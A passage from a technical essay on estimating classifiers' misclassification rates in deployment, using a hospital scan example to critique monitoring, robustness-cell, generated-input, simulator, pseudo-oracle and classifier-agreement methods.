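The pmi can change after the hospital starts using the model. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the correction to detect when a model has become too unreliable. At each time step, the monitor gets a few inputs with trusted labels and more with only machine-made labels. It calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, and raises an alarm if this bound exceeds an upper bound on the original error rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

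A monitor that checks every day has many chances to raise a false alarm, so Zhang and colleagues use a bound that holds at all time steps simultaneously. They prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however inaccurate the machine-made labels are. In their main experiments, they set this limit at 25%, which would be high for a hospital.

They compared the method with a monitor that uses only the trusted labels. Both got one trusted label per step, and the new method also got 15 unlabelled inputs. In an image test with gradually increasing noise, the true average error rate passed the alarm threshold at step 600. The new method raised the alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels collected during deployment raised no alarm during the test. In another test, a language model was given harder questions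 from step 200, and its average error rate passed the threshold at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530.

More accurate machine labels led to earlier alarms. In the language-model test, when the weight adapted to past data, the alarm came on average at step 509 with the smallest labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

The improvement over the labels-only monitor is modest, partly because the correction widens the range of possible estimates. An ordinary error rate lies between 0 and 1, but a corrected estimate from a single step can range from −1 to 2 at full weight. The bound has to allow for this wider range, so the method gives earlier alarms only if the correction reduces the variance enough to compensate. Late labels also delay the alarm, by two years if it takes that long to confirm that a patient is healthy.

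### Small samples and rare errors

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the tester estimates the standard error from the sample. At the hospital, the estimated standard error depends on about five checker mistakes. The sample has a 5% chance of containing none of the 300 errors the checker missed. If such a sample also contains two wrongly rejected outputs, the unweighted interval runs from about 0.4% to 0.98% and excludes the true pmi of 1%.

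A better checker can make the problem worse. Suppose it catches 95% of the errors and wrongly rejects only 0.02% of the correct outputs. It makes about 70 mistakes on the 100,000 scans, so a sample of 1,000 has a 50% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the usual formula gives a pmi of 0.97% ± 0.06 percentage points. But the failure-free rule only establishes that the checker is wrong on fewer than 0.3% of scans, so the pmi could be anywhere from 0.67% to 1.27%. That range is five times as wide as the usual interval, though still narrower than the 0.48% to 1.83% from ten errors among 1,000 labels.

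Lee and colleagues reduce this problem for the Rogan-Gladen formula by adding one success and one failure to each count before calculating the interval. If a judge correctly rejects all ten wrong answers in the sample, they treat its specificity as 11/12, or 92%, instead of 100%. This prevents a standard error of zero but adds no evidence about the judge's accuracy.

The best weight also has to be estimated from the data. The weighted estimate is guaranteed to be no worse than an estimate from the labels alone if the weight is the true best one or the sample is large. The hospital's tester would have to estimate the weight from about seven errors that the checker caught. Zhang and colleagues calculate each step's weight only from earlier data, which keeps the estimate unbiased but does not make the weight more accurate.

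For very reliable models, the checker may not save any labels. Suppose a new model makes so few errors that the checker accepts all 100,000 outputs and the 1,000 trusted labels show no errors. The corrected estimate and its standard error are then both zero. But the checker might miss every error this model makes, so the 95% bound on the pmi is still 0.3%, the same as without a checker. If the tester knew that the checker catches at least 70% of the model's errors, the bound would fall to about 0.004%. The tester would have to learn that from this model's errors, though, and the sample contains none.

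## Extending known labels to nearby and generated inputs

If a biopsy confirms the diagnosis for one scan, the same label almost certainly fits a copy of that scan with a little more noise. A tester can therefore use one verified label for many test inputs, as long as the changes don't affect the correct answer. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues based a method for estimating the pmi on this idea, and Dong and colleagues extended it to images and robots. Other testers generate entirely new inputs and take the labels from an older input or a simulator.

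### Robustness to the true label

Robustness alone is weak evidence of reliability, because a classifier can give the same wrong answer after every small change to an input. Dong and colleagues therefore measure robustness to the true label, or "astuteness". For a small region where every input has the true label y, astuteness is the probability that the classifier answers y for an input from that region. One minus astuteness is the region's pmi. To calculate it, the tester needs a region where all inputs share a known true label.

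### How far a label extends

The size of the regions depends on a property called r-separation, which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, define as follows: classes are r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. They then compared the smallest distances in four image collections with the size of the changes that researchers usually make when they test robustness:

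| Collection | Usual size of change | Smallest distance between training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every collection, the smallest distance is at least three times the usual change, but a few bad examples can distort it. SVHN contains a duplicated image with conflicting labels, so its smallest distance was zero until Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images. They did something similar for Restricted ImageNet. A small dataset makes r look too large, because adding images can lower the minimum but never raise it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove that the underlying classes are separated.

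At the hospital, the estimate of r could be far too large. If a faint tumour changes no pixel by more than 0.04, a scan with the tumour and the same scan without it are at most 0.04 apart, so the true r is at most 0.02. But the healthy and diseased scans in the hospital's collection come from different patients and differ much more, so the tester would calculate a much larger r.

### From cells to a pmi

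Zhao and colleagues explain their method with a set of points in a square, which the company Siemens Mobility published as a challenge in assessing AI. Each point has one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has six steps:

1. Find the smallest distance between known points with different labels. Here it is 0.004013. (Zhao and colleagues call this whole distance r, whereas Yang's r is half of it.)
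2. Divide the square into cells slightly narrower than this distance. With sides of 0.004, there are 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
3. Estimate each cell's share of real use, Opᵢ. Zhao and colleagues replace every known point with a smooth hill and add up the hills, a technique called kernel density estimation. The total height at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area, approximates its share.
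4. Give each cell a label.
5. Run the classifier on random points from each cell. The share of answers that differ from the cell's label is the cell's error rate, λᵢ.
6. Add up the results:

λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ

For example, a cell with 0.1% of the use and an error rate of 20% adds 0.02 percentage points to the pmi.

The third step needs data that represent real use, but the data can be unlabeled. The fifth step assumes that real inputs are spread evenly within each cell.

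Both factors in the sum are estimates, so each has a variance. If all the estimates are independent, the variance of the total is

V(λ) = Σ [λᵢ² V(Opᵢ) + Opᵢ² V(λᵢ) + V(λᵢ) V(Opᵢ)]

The 97.5% upper confidence bound is then the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. For the Siemens points, the estimated pmi is 0.4891% and the bound is 0.4899%. (The published table lists a variance of 0.000004, but the bound follows only if that number is the standard deviation.)

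This bound is probably much too tight. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify, and the third step clearly violates it. They gave each hill a width parameter of 0.2, 50 times the width of a cell, so one extra data point raises the estimated use of thousands of neighbouring cells together. The formula leaves out this dependence.

### Cells without labels

The fourth step distinguishes three kinds of cell:

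- **Normal cells** contain known points with a single label, which becomes the cell's label.
- **Cross-boundary cells** contain known points with different labels. The tester counts every answer in them as wrong.
- **Empty cells** contain no known points. The tester runs the classifier on random points in the cell and takes its most common answer as the label.

The rule for cross-boundary cells is cautious but rarely applies. The cells are narrower than the smallest distance between points with conflicting labels, so a cell can contain a conflict only when new labelled data arrive.

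The rule for empty cells is circular because the classifier supplies the labels for its own test. Suppose it answers "green" for every point in an empty cell where the correct label is "red". The tester labels the cell "green" and measures an error rate of 0%, although the true rate is 100%. If the classifier answers "green" for 70% of the points and "red" for 30%, the tester still labels the cell "green" and measures an error rate of 30% instead of 70%.

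Mistakes of this kind make the classifier look more accurate than it is. Let f(y) be the share of points in the cell for which the classifier answers y, and let t be the true label. The measured error rate is 1 minus the largest f(y), and the true rate is 1 minus f(t). Since f(t) cannot exceed the largest f(y), the measured rate is never higher than the true one, apart from random variation in the sample.

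Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier is more accurate than random guessing in every cell. This guarantees that the most common answer in a cell is correct when there are two classes, but not when there are ten. A ten-class classifier could label 15% of a cell correctly, which is better than the 10% expected from guessing, and give the same wrong answer for the other 85%.

They acknowledge that the assumption fails if there are "failure regions" where the classifier does worse than guessing, and they suggest paying people to label those. But without labels, a cell in which every answer is wrong looks the same as one in which every answer is right. If 1% of real use falls in cells where every answer is wrong, the estimated pmi is one percentage point too low. The confidence bound does not account for this error, because the measured error rate and variance in those cells are both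 zero.

### Why the estimates differ from the test error

The 2021 results include two more sets of artificial points and two image collections:

| Data | Test error | Average error rate of cells, unweighted | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens points | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse artificial points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense artificial points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |
| MNIST | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
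| CIFAR-10 | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

For the points, the estimates are lower than the test error, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the networks being robust. For the Siemens points, weighting by use raises the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the two classes meet near the middle of the square, where errors and data points are common.

For the sparse points, the method's estimate of the pmi is about a tenth of the test error, and its upper bound is only 0.832%. Robustness is unlikely to fully explain this gap, because the test error is already an unbiased estimate of the pmi if the test points represent real use, as the method assumes of its data.

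The rule for empty cells could explain much of this gap. Where the classifier puts the line between red and green slightly in the wrong place, all its answers are wrong in a strip of cells. If those cells are empty, the tester counts all the answers as correct. An empty cell adds errors only if the classifier's own dividing line passes through it. This would also explain why the gap is largest for the sparse points, which presumably leave more cells empty, and smallest for the dense ones.

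For images, the estimates are higher than the test error because image networks are less robust, and small changes to an image cause errors that do not occur on the original test images. On MNIST, the error rate is lower in the most-used cells, so weighting reduces the average from 10.7% to 3.7%. On CIFAR-10, the estimated use of the cells is nearly even, so weighting barely changes the average. Whether the 23.4% estimate is closer to the true pmi than the 8.5% test error depends on how often real inputs contain such small changes.

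### Compromises for images

An MNIST image has 784 pixels. Splitting each pixel's range in two would divide the input space into about 10²³⁶ cells, too many to test. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed each image with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to represent an image with a few numbers and reconstruct it from them. They used 8 numbers for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and divided this compressed space into cells. For samples from each cell, they measured how often small pixel changes caused an error.

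They tested only the most-used cells, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported speeds, testing these cells one at a time would take about 20 hours for MNIST and 43 hours for CIFAR-10. They reported no variances or confidence bounds for the images.

The tester still has to assume something about the untested cells. Zhao and colleagues suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of the estimated use, then assuming either that the classifier misclassifies every input in the rest or that the rest are like the tested ones. Assuming every input is misclassified adds one percentage point to the pmi, so the tester cannot claim a pmi below 1%. Treating the untested cells like the tested ones assumes that rare inputs are no harder than common ones.

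Dong and colleagues replaced these cells with regions of pixel changes around reconstructed images from the dataset. They picked k regions at random and calculated

estimated pmi = Σ wᵢ λᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the estimated density of use around image i. Each region comes from an image with a known label, so this version does not need the rule for empty cells.

However, the weights seem to count common inputs twice. If the dataset represents real use, as the method assumes, random sampling already picks common kinds of image more often. Suppose 90% of the hospital's scans are standard, with a pmi of 1%, and 10% are unusual, with a pmi of 10%. The overall pmi is 1.9%. If both kinds occupy equally large parts of the compressed space, each standard scan also gets nine times the weight of an unusual one, and the formula gives about 1.1%.

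Extra copies of an image also add less evidence than the same number of new images, because they provide information about noise but not about other patients. If the hospital's tester makes 1,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 labelled scans, the test has a million inputs. But if the classifier misclassifies ten of the scans and all their copies, the standard error of the pmi is 0.315 percentage points, the same as for 1,000 labels without copies.

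Sampling can also miss rare errors within one region. Mu and Lim (2024), in *Towards Precise Observations of Neural Model Robustness in Classification*, warn that approximate methods can therefore overestimate robustness, and use an exact binomial test instead.

### When noise is not typical of real use

Dong and colleagues also tested networks after adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to mislead the network. On CIFAR-10, this raised the ordinary test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but lowered the estimated pmi. A tester who relied on the estimate would choose the network that makes almost twice as many errors on unaltered images. That would be a good choice only if real images often contained the kind of noise the method adds.

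The method adds this noise evenly because the tester does not know how real inputs vary within such a small region. In a companion paper on test generation, Zhao and colleagues suggest measuring how natural an input looks as a substitute for this knowledge. But they point out that an input can look natural and still be very unlikely in use.

Dong and colleagues applied the method to two robots, one of which was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its docking cage. They discarded images with more than one object so that each had a single label, which may have removed some of the harder cases. Engineers can then use the estimated pmi in a fault tree, a diagram for calculating how component failures lead to an accident. In one branch of the team's tree, a misclassification causes the vehicle to lose its safe distance from the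 equipment it inspects.

The second robot was a real ground vehicle that recognised five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training had lowered the estimated pmi for the underwater vehicle, but here it reduced average precision, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the classifier less reliable overall. For both robots, the estimates stabilised as the researchers sampled more regions, but this does not rule out bias.

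### Small changes that alter the correct label

All of these estimates assume that nearby inputs share a label. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) gives the usual justification that human perception supplies the ground truth for image datasets and small changes to an image do not affect it.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, found many cases where a small change to an image of a handwritten digit changed the label people gave it. For each image, their program searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to alter the original within a fixed limit per pixel. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered images, and the researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70%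 of the people agreed on a new one.

| Largest change to any pixel | Label changed, automatic edits | Label changed, edits by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Dong and colleagues used a limit of 0.3 for MNIST. This meets the method's condition, since half of the smallest distance between differently labelled digits is about 0.369. Yet some images within the limit of a labelled digit have a different correct label. For CIFAR-10 their limit was 0.1, and Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which changes of about 0.098 reliably misled human labellers. The condition doesn't prevent these problems because it is based only on distances between collected images, and the region around each image also contains images outside the collection.

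When a change alters the correct label, a classifier that keeps its old answer is wrong, but the tester counts it as right. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this on a network mathematically proven to keep giving the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4. On 100 automatically edited digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's new labels only 63% of the time. On digits edited by hand, its answers matched people's labels 12% of the time.

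These edits were deliberate. Random noise of the same size would rarely turn a 3 into a 5. The cell method uses random changes, so altered labels probably have little effect on its estimates. But random changes also test little except how the classifier handles noise. A new patient's scan usually differs from every labelled scan by much more than r, so the known labels do not extend to it.

A better measure of distance could solve this problem. If it always placed inputs of the same class closer together than inputs of different classes, a tester could label any input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known one. However, Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

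### Generated test images

Test generators alter inputs more freely to find errors. They start from an image with a known label, search for a version that the classifier labels differently, and report it as a failure. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked whether these failures were real. They ran five generators on three image collections, and 220 people labelled the results, two people per image. Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person can confidently assign it to one of the classes, even if it looks unrealistic. The table gives the share of valid images that kept their original label, excluding images whose two labellers disagreed about validity.

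| Generator | What it alters | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | Compressed representation | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Features inside a generative network | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | Outline of the digit | 93% | 9% | not tested |

The ImageNet figures come from only 20 images per generator. On SVHN, Sinvad reported 100 failures. The two people agreed on whether 74 of these images were valid and considered 67 valid, but only about six had kept their original label. In most of the others, Sinvad had turned one recognisable digit into another, so the classifier's answer may have been correct even though it was counted as a failure.

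Automatic checks do not solve this problem. Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that check whether an image resembles the classifier's training data. The programs' results matched human judgments 78% of the time, but they show only whether an image is valid, not whether its label has changed. The programs also classified every generated ImageNet image as valid, including some that people found meaningless.

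Newer image generators can also produce images that are invalid or no longer match their original label. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared three kinds of generator with the help of 364 people. In one test with pictures of pizza, a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, produced 71 apparent failures. People judged 70 of the images valid, and 65 had kept their label. With house numbers and larger changes, the same kind of model produced 95 apparent failures, of which 22 were valid and only four had kept their label.

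More recent work still relies on human judgment or on the assumption that a changed input keeps its label. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that researchers use both automatic checks and manual inspection to judge whether generated inputs are valid. In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026), people judge whether each image has kept its label and can answer "unsure". *TestifAI* (2026) tests classifiers with changes such as rotation that "are expected to preserve their true label".

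Even with correct labels, the failure rate on generated inputs is not the pmi. In the house-number test, the generator kept searching from each starting image until it found an apparent failure, and it succeeded for all 95. To estimate the pmi, the tester would also need to know how often such images occur in use.

### Labels from simulators

A simulator can label images automatically because it generates each one from a known object. Dong and colleagues used one for the underwater vehicle, collecting the training images in a large simulated pool and running the missions in a simulated copy of their laboratory's wave tank. These tests could not reveal errors that occur only in real water. The researchers accept simulation as evidence for safety only if, among other conditions, engineers can justify its realism, it covers enough situations, and some real tests confirm it.

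Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, examine the same problem for self-driving cars. Developers often simulate dangerous situations instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. To turn the results into a failure rate, a tester must weight each situation by how often it occurs, as in the formula for cells, and must know how much simulated failures differ from real ones. They find no rigorous way to convert a simulator's level of realism into a measure of risk, and propose an initial measure of how well synthetic tests reproduce real-world risk.

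One way to check a simulator is to recreate real, labelled scenes in it and compare the classifier's answers on each pair. Matching error rates are not enough, because the errors may fall on different scenes. If the classifier misreads ten of 1,000 real scenes and ten of the simulated copies, but only two scenes are in both groups, the simulator is probably causing different errors from those in real use. The check also needs real labels, which the simulator was meant to replace. With only ten errors in 1,000 real scenes, the check can confirm a simulated error rate of 1% only roughly.

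Simulation can also supply labels when a decision has prevented the outcome that would need labelling. When a car's safety monitor makes it brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, and a safe outcome does not prove that braking was necessary. In their 2026 paper on driving logs, Salako and Muhammad describe how researchers reconstruct the missing outcome from data recorded before the intervention. Some also model how other road users would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the simulation model and may not be definitive.

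We can observe a missed intervention, but we need a simulation to show that an intervention was unnecessary. Suppose the monitor in the example log intervened 500 times. If the simulation mislabels 1% of these interventions, five labels are wrong, which is more than the two unnecessary interventions in the log.

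## Judging classifiers by comparing them with each other

A tester can also run several classifiers on the same unlabelled inputs and compare their answers. When two classifiers disagree about an input, at least one is wrong, but when they agree, they may both be right or may both have made the same mistake. Any reliability estimate based on comparison therefore depends on an assumption about how often classifiers are wrong on the same input.

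### Votes, metamorphic tests and invariants

The simplest pseudo-oracle of this kind is a majority vote, which software testers call cross-referencing. The tester trains several classifiers for the same task, runs them all on an input and treats the most common answer as correct.

Metamorphic testing instead compares one classifier's answers on related inputs, using rules such as "a scan and its mirror image have the same diagnosis". If the hospital's model gives different answers for the two images, exactly one answer is wrong, because there are only two classes. Suppose this happens for 600 of the 100,000 scans. The 200,000 answers then include at least 600 errors, so the average error rate on scans and mirror images is at least 0.3%. The test gives no useful upper limit on the error rate, because it can't detect cases where the model misses a tumour in both images.

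Guerriero, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing operational accuracy of CNN-based image classifiers using an oracle surrogate*, describe a pseudo-oracle called ICOS that checks invariants, which are rules that a correct answer should never break. It uses three kinds:

- **Hand-written rules** come from knowledge of how people use the classifier. For example, a camera that points at a garden should not produce the answer "airplane".
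- **Rules from the training data** link patterns of pixels to classes. A decision-tree program finds them automatically.
- **Rules from the classifier's outputs** describe the class probabilities that normally accompany correct answers. Another program learns them from labelled validation images.

ICOS counts an answer as wrong if it breaks any of these rules.

### Substitutes that err in opposite directions

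In an early experiment in Naples, Guerriero (2020) compared a vote with a rule-based pseudo-oracle of the ICOS type. *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* reports five repetitions of a test on 20,000 images, using a digit-reading network whose true accuracy was about 96%. The pseudo-oracle always underestimated this accuracy, at 92% to 93%, because it rejected many correct answers. A vote with two other networks always overestimated it, at about 98.5%.

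The vote gave an error rate of about 1.4% when the true rate was about 4%, so it must have missed at least 64% of the errors. Guerriero argues, reasonably, that underestimating reliability is usually better than overestimating it, but a set of rules is not guaranteed to err in that direction on another classifier.

The later ICOS experiments covered 12 networks and added SelfChecker, a tool that compares the features in a network's inner layers with its final answer. Voting caught only 29% to 50% of the errors. Guerriero and colleagues explain that the networks had learned from the same images and so tended to agree even when wrong.

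A pseudo-oracle reports the errors it catches plus the correct answers it wrongly rejects. If p is the true error rate, c the share of errors caught and f the share of correct answers rejected, then

reported error rate = p·c + (1 − p)·f

For one of the digit-reading networks, the measured values of c and f give these results:

| Pseudo-oracle | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Reported rate if p is 4% | Reported rate if p is 1% |
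|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50% | 0.4% | 2.4% | 0.9% |
| ICOS | 78% | 0.75% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| SelfChecker | 80% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 6.1% |

ICOS's estimate for this task is accurate only because its missed errors and false alarms nearly cancel out at the networks' average error rate of about 4%. For a network with an error rate of 1%, the same ICOS would estimate 1.5%. On three networks for ImageNet photographs, it rejected about 40% of the correct answers on average. With those averages, it would estimate an error rate of about 60% when the true rate was 48%.

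The hand-written rules also contained a lot of information from the true labels. For the digits, Guerriero and colleagues imagined three input forms, one of which accepted only the digits 2 and 5. The image collection has no such forms, so they had to use the true labels to assign images to them. This made any answer other than 2 or 5 on that form certainly wrong. Without the hand-written rules, ICOS caught only 13% of the errors on digits, though it still caught 58% to 72% on the photographs.

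### Using a pseudo-oracle to decide when to label

A pseudo-oracle can still save labels if the tester uses it to decide when labeling is needed. In *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2023) propose a cycle in which a pseudo-oracle estimates the accuracy of each new batch of inputs. If the estimate falls below 80%, or more than five percentage points below the accuracy measured before release, people label a sample of 500 inputs, and developers use these labels to retrain the network.

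The researchers tested the cycle on eight batches of 1,000 digits. From the fourth batch on, they swapped the correct labels of twos and sevens, which reduced the network's accuracy from 86% to 70%. A pseudo-oracle with hand-written rules estimated the accuracy at 68% and triggered the labelling, which gave an estimate of 71%. After three rounds of labelling and retraining, the accuracy rose to 89%.

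SelfChecker estimated the network's accuracy on the fourth batch at 87% and never triggered any labelling. The network's accuracy stayed at about 70% for the remaining batches. Only the correct answers had changed, not the images or the network's answers, so SelfChecker had nothing to detect.

The hand-written rules detected the swap because twos and sevens belonged to different forms. In the ICOS experiments, swapping sixes and eights made every pseudo-oracle fail, because both digits belonged to the same group. A safer cycle would also label a few random inputs from every batch. On fifty labeled inputs, a classifier would make about seven errors at 86% accuracy and 15 at 70%, so even a small sample would soon raise suspicion.

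### How three classifiers reveal their accuracies

Voting treats the majority as correct, but a more sophisticated method allows the majority to be wrong and calculates each classifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. *Comparing the Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Chen, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2021) explains the version for three classifiers and two classes.

Write each answer as +1 for "diseased" or −1 for "healthy", and let y be the correct answer in the same code. If f₁ is the first classifier's answer, the product f₁y is +1 when the classifier is right and −1 when it is wrong. Its average is therefore

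a₁ = accuracy − (1 − accuracy) = 2 × accuracy − 1

The tester cannot calculate a₁ directly without knowing y. But y² is always 1, so f₁f₂ = (f₁y)(f₂y). If the two classifiers make mistakes independently, the average of this product is the product of the averages:

m₁₂ = a₁a₂

The tester can measure m₁₂ without labels, because it is the share of inputs on which the classifiers agree minus the share on which they disagree. A third classifier gives two more equations, m₁₃ = a₁a₃ and m₂₃ = a₂a₃. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves a₁², so

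a₁ = √(m₁₂ · m₁₃ / m₂₃)

Suppose the three classifiers have accuracies of 90%, 85% and 80%. Their values of a are then 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the tester measures pairwise products of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. The formula gives √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8 for the first classifier, which corresponds to its true accuracy of 90%.

The square root could also be negative. Three classifiers that are wrong on 90%, 85% and 80% of inputs would produce the same three products. The tester therefore has to assume that most of the classifiers are better than chance.

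The independence assumption matters more. Suppose the first two classifiers are wrong together on 4% of inputs, instead of the 1.5% expected if their errors were independent, while their accuracies stay the same. They then agree more often, which raises m₁₂ from 0.56 to 0.66.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Estimate with independent mistakes | Estimate when the first two share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
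| First | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Second | 85% | 85% | 88% |
| Third | 80% | 80% | 78% |

The two related classifiers look better than they are, and the independent one looks worse. The equations still have an exact solution because there are only three products and three unknowns, so the tester gets no warning that the estimates are wrong.

### From doctors' disagreements to latent classes

Statisticians call this approach latent-class analysis, because the correct class is latent, or unobserved. Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979. Their method starts with a guess at the correct labels, estimates each observer's error rates from them, uses those rates to improve the labels, and repeats until the results settle. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, point out that this procedure guarantees only a local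 maximum, which is the best among nearby solutions but may not be the best overall.

In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that doctors can estimate the accuracy of two medical tests without knowing who has the disease, if they use both tests in two populations with different disease rates. Each population gives three independent proportions, which makes six in total, enough to estimate the six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two disease rates). The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations and that the tests' mistakes are independent among people with the disease and among people without it.

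The simple formula for three classifiers also assumes that each is equally accurate on both classes. At the hospital, this assumption can make useless classifiers look excellent. Suppose three programs each flag a random 1% of scans. Any two of them agree about 98% of the time, and the formula gives each an accuracy of 99%. Their true accuracy is 98%, but their sensitivity is only 1%.

Jaffe and colleagues avoid this by using covariances, which measure whether two classifiers agree more often than their separate flag rates would produce by chance. The three random programs have covariances of zero, which correctly shows they are no better than chance. If the tester knows how common the disease is, the covariances and flag rates give each classifier's sensitivity and specificity. If not, the tester can estimate the disease rate from how three classifiers vary together.

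For rare diseases, the result depends heavily on that rate. With the correct rate of 1%, the method gives the hospital model's true sensitivity of 90% if the other classifiers' mistakes are independent. If the tester assumes 1.2%, the estimate drops to 82%. With 0.8%, it slightly exceeds 100%, which is impossible.

### Shared mistakes that more classifiers do not reveal

With four or more classifiers, the tester can partly check whether their mistakes are independent. If they all are, m₁₂ × m₃₄ must equal m₁₃ × m₂₄, since both are the product of all four accuracies in the ±1 code. If only the first two classifiers share mistakes, m₁₂ × m₃₄ will be larger than m₁₃ × m₂₄.

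Chen and colleagues also propose a correction for cases where a few classifiers are related. Suppose two of six classifiers are related. The tester can estimate the accuracy of one of these two using any two of the other five classifiers, which gives ten estimates. Only four of them involve its relative, so the median is correct apart from sampling error. On a real task, the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, was 64.8 for labels inferred without the correction, 68.1 with it, and 71.8 when the researchers measured accuracies on labelled data. Without the correction, adding more unlabelled inputs does not remove the bias from unrecognised relationships.

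But no such check works if all the classifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose an imaging fault makes 5% of the scans look like the wrong class. Three classifiers match the class the scans appear to show 90%, 85% and 80% of the time, and their deviations from it are independent. The formula then gives those percentages as their accuracies, although the true accuracies are 86%, 81.5% and 77%. Adding more classifiers of this kind would not help, because the formula measures their agreement with the misleading appearance. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly concludes that the scores and disagreements of AI judges that score answers cannot identify an error common to all the judges without outside evidence or further assumptions.

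The effect is large for accurate classifiers. If three models each have a pmi of 1%, and each pair is wrong together on 0.5% of inputs, the formula gives a pmi of about 0.5%, half the true figure. When errors are rare, the formula leaves out almost all shared mistakes.

### An experiment with 27 programs

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before anyone used it for neural networks. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a voter picks the most common output. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written independently at two universities. According to Ganssle, an engineer who writes about embedded systems, each version ran a million tests. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independent errors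 did not hold for this program.

A follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), reports that the individual versions were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input much more often than expected. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responds that critics had described the work inaccurately.

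Testing cannot easily show that highly reliable versions fail independently either. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 inputs, and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in ten billion. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 30 billion tests without a joint failure. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli therefore argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for life-critical software, and that subjective arguments for it are too weak.

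The question is relevant again because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of a program. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with this.

### Errors that break logical rules

Logic can provide some of the missing outside evidence. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017), Platanios, Poon and colleagues studied classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories such as "city" and "animal". Nothing is both a city and an animal, so if one classifier labels a phrase "city" and another labels it "animal", at least one is wrong. Likewise, every cat is an animal, so "cat" and "not an animal" cannot both be right for the same phrase.

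The method turns these constraints into weighted rules and adds others under which a classifier's answer matches the truth unless the classifier has made an error. A program then looks for the labels and error rates that break the rules least.

Platanios and colleagues tested six classifiers on 553,940 noun phrases. With seven mutually exclusive categories, their estimates of the classifiers' error rates were off by an average of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for the best earlier method. With 11 categories and a richer set of constraints, the averages were about 3.0 points for their method and 4.9 for the best earlier one.

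An average error of 2.5 points would be too large for the hospital, whose model has a pmi of 1%. Constraints also miss mistakes that are logically consistent, such as when every classifier labels a town as a lake and none labels it as a city.

### Adding a few labels

Even a few labeled inputs remove some of the ambiguity. The method of Shanmugam and colleagues fits a distribution of confidence scores to each class for all the classifiers jointly, so it does not have to assume that their mistakes are independent.

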